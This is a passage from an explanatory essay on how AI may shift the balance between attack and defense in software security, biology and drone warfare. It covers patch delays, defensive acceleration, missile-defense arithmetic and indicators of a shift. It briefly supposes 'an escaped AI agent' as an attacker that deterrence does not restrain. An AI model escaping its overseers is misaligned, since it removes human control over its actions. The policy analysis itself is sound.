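Rare disasters also take a long time to show up in averages. Suppose a new technology creates a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills a tenth of humanity. That adds an average of 10 deaths per 100,000 people a year, but a 50-year record would have a 95 percent chance of containing no such attack. The absence of a large biological attack since sequencing became cheap is therefore only weak evidence that the risk has stayed low.

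Tabarrok's explanation works best for states, which have a lot to lose. It works less well for a terrorist who expects to die, or for an escaped AI agent. It also doesn't apply to a hospital that only defends itself and gains nothing when attack gets cheaper.

Even if the balance eventually returns to where it was, the delay can be expensive, and owners who go bankrupt in the meantime do not benefit from the recovery. If a new kind of attack costs owners 4 percent of their output each year until defenses catch up, a three-month delay costs them 1 percent of a year's output and a three-year delay 12 percent.

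AI may be advancing faster than some defenders can adapt. Health care organizations take 491 days on average to install a software fix. At the pace the AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026, the length of hacking tasks AI can handle would grow about elevenfold in that time. Past stability is more reassuring for defenses that companies can update in days, such as DNA screening software.

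### Choosing the direction by building defenses first

Some people would rather influence the balance than predict it. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, promotes "defensive acceleration", which means speeding up the development of technologies that protect people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's older idea of differential technology development has a similar aim.

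The Course Correct criticizes the idea of preparing defenses in advance, but also explains its appeal. Engineers usually make a technology safer by releasing early versions and learning from the results, but that is too dangerous if the first failure could be a catastrophe. It is also hard to forecast what a new technology will do, so it makes sense to have defenses ready.

The essay objects that a defense in one conflict can make another conflict worse. A country that stockpiles defensive equipment against one neighbor may frighten another into buying offensive weapons. The essay also cites missile defense as a defensive technology that can be destabilizing.

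Suppose a country has 100 nuclear missiles and believes that 20 must be able to reach its rival to deter an attack. If the rival builds a system that stops 90 percent of them, only 10 would get through. The country then needs 200 missiles to restore its deterrent. If it builds them, both sides will have spent more and neither will be safer. Until the new missiles are ready, the rival may think it could strike first and survive the response.

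Even respirators could help an attacker, because a state that had enough for its own population would have less to fear from a disease it released itself. Sharing stockpiles with other countries would reduce the danger, since the disease would then do less harm to the intended victims too. A fix for a software flaw carries less of this risk if every user receives it, because no country gains protection that its rivals lack.

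The Course Correct says some defensive technology is likely to be very useful, especially in biology. Its criticism of defensive acceleration is strongest when rival states can each attack the other, and weaker when the likely attacker is a small group that nobody's defenses would frighten or protect. Supporters of defensive acceleration therefore still have to predict how other countries will respond to what they build.

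### From the price of one task to the total share

The price of a single task is the easiest thing to predict. AI of a given ability has been getting cheaper so quickly that an attack that costs $4,000 in computing today will probably cost much less next year. But short-term trends can mislead. When the AI Security Institute shortened its estimate of the doubling time for hacking tasks from eight months to 4.7, the implied growth over two years rose from eightfold to 34-fold.

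In laboratory biology, the error was in the other direction. When Hong and colleagues planned their trial with novices, they assumed that about eight times as many people with AI would finish the core tasks as actually did. They used this assumption to choose the size of the trial, not as a formal forecast. But anyone who had used it to predict the balance would have greatly overestimated the danger from novices with mid-2025 models.

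The direction in which the balance in one domain will move over the next year or so is harder to predict, because a forecaster has to know which step is holding each side back as well as which tasks are getting easier. In software, AI has made flaws easier to find while maintainers struggle to fix them, so systems that rarely receive updates will probably become more exposed. In the air war over Ukraine, the share of Russia's jet drones that got through halved between October and early November 2026 but rose again later that month, so a forecast that the share would keep falling would have been wrong within weeks.

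Long-term forecasts are mostly conditional. As searching for software flaws gets cheaper, defense should eventually benefit more than attack if software makers find most of the flaws, fix them and get the fixes installed. Clean air should remain useful against new pathogens if governments maintain the equipment. These forecasts are good reasons to fund maintainers and filters, but they don't show that anyone will fund them.

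The total security share is the hardest to predict over the long run. Next year's spending is fairly easy to predict because budgets change slowly. Gartner's forecast for 2026 barely changed in a year, despite the jump in AI's ability to find flaws. But over a decade, the share also depends on politics, law, alliances, wealth, and how many losses owners choose to accept. In the model with simultaneous choices, spending peaks when attack and defense are evenly matched, so knowing that θ will double isn't enough to predict whether owners will spend more or less.

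### Signs that the balance has shifted

Losses and defensive spending are more informative together than separately. If θ rises from 0.5 to 1 in the model where the owner builds defenses first, spending falls from $50 to $25 but losses rise from zero to $50, so the combined cost rises from $50 to $75. In every model above of a single owner and a single attacker, the combined cost rises with θ, even when spending falls. It can also rise because there are more attackers or they value the property more, so researchers would need to compare similar owners facing similar threats.

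Such data will always be late and incomplete. The table lists other observations that would show a shift earlier in particular domains.

| What to measure | Evidence of easier attack | Evidence of easier defense |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks on test networks with active defenders | Success approaches the rate on undefended networks | Success stays low as attacking models improve |
| Serious flaws that each new AI model finds in the same old code | The number stays high | The number falls toward zero |
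| Time from a published fix to the first attack, compared with the time owners take to install it | Attackers move further ahead | Most owners install the fix first |
| Smallest victims that skilled attackers choose | Victims get smaller | Victims get larger |
| Attacker's cost for each drone that reaches its target | Cost falls | Cost rises |

For biology, the most useful measurement would be a repeat of the novice trial with newer models and more participants. If the group with AI did much better than the group without it, that would suggest that the main barrier to attack is weakening. Tests of whether DNA screening catches newly designed proteins would show how well one of the defenses is keeping up.

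The number of software flaws that companies report is a poor indicator by itself, because it rises when defenders search harder. Counts of blocked attacks have a similar weakness, because they can double either when attackers try twice as often or when a company's software starts detecting attempts it used to miss.
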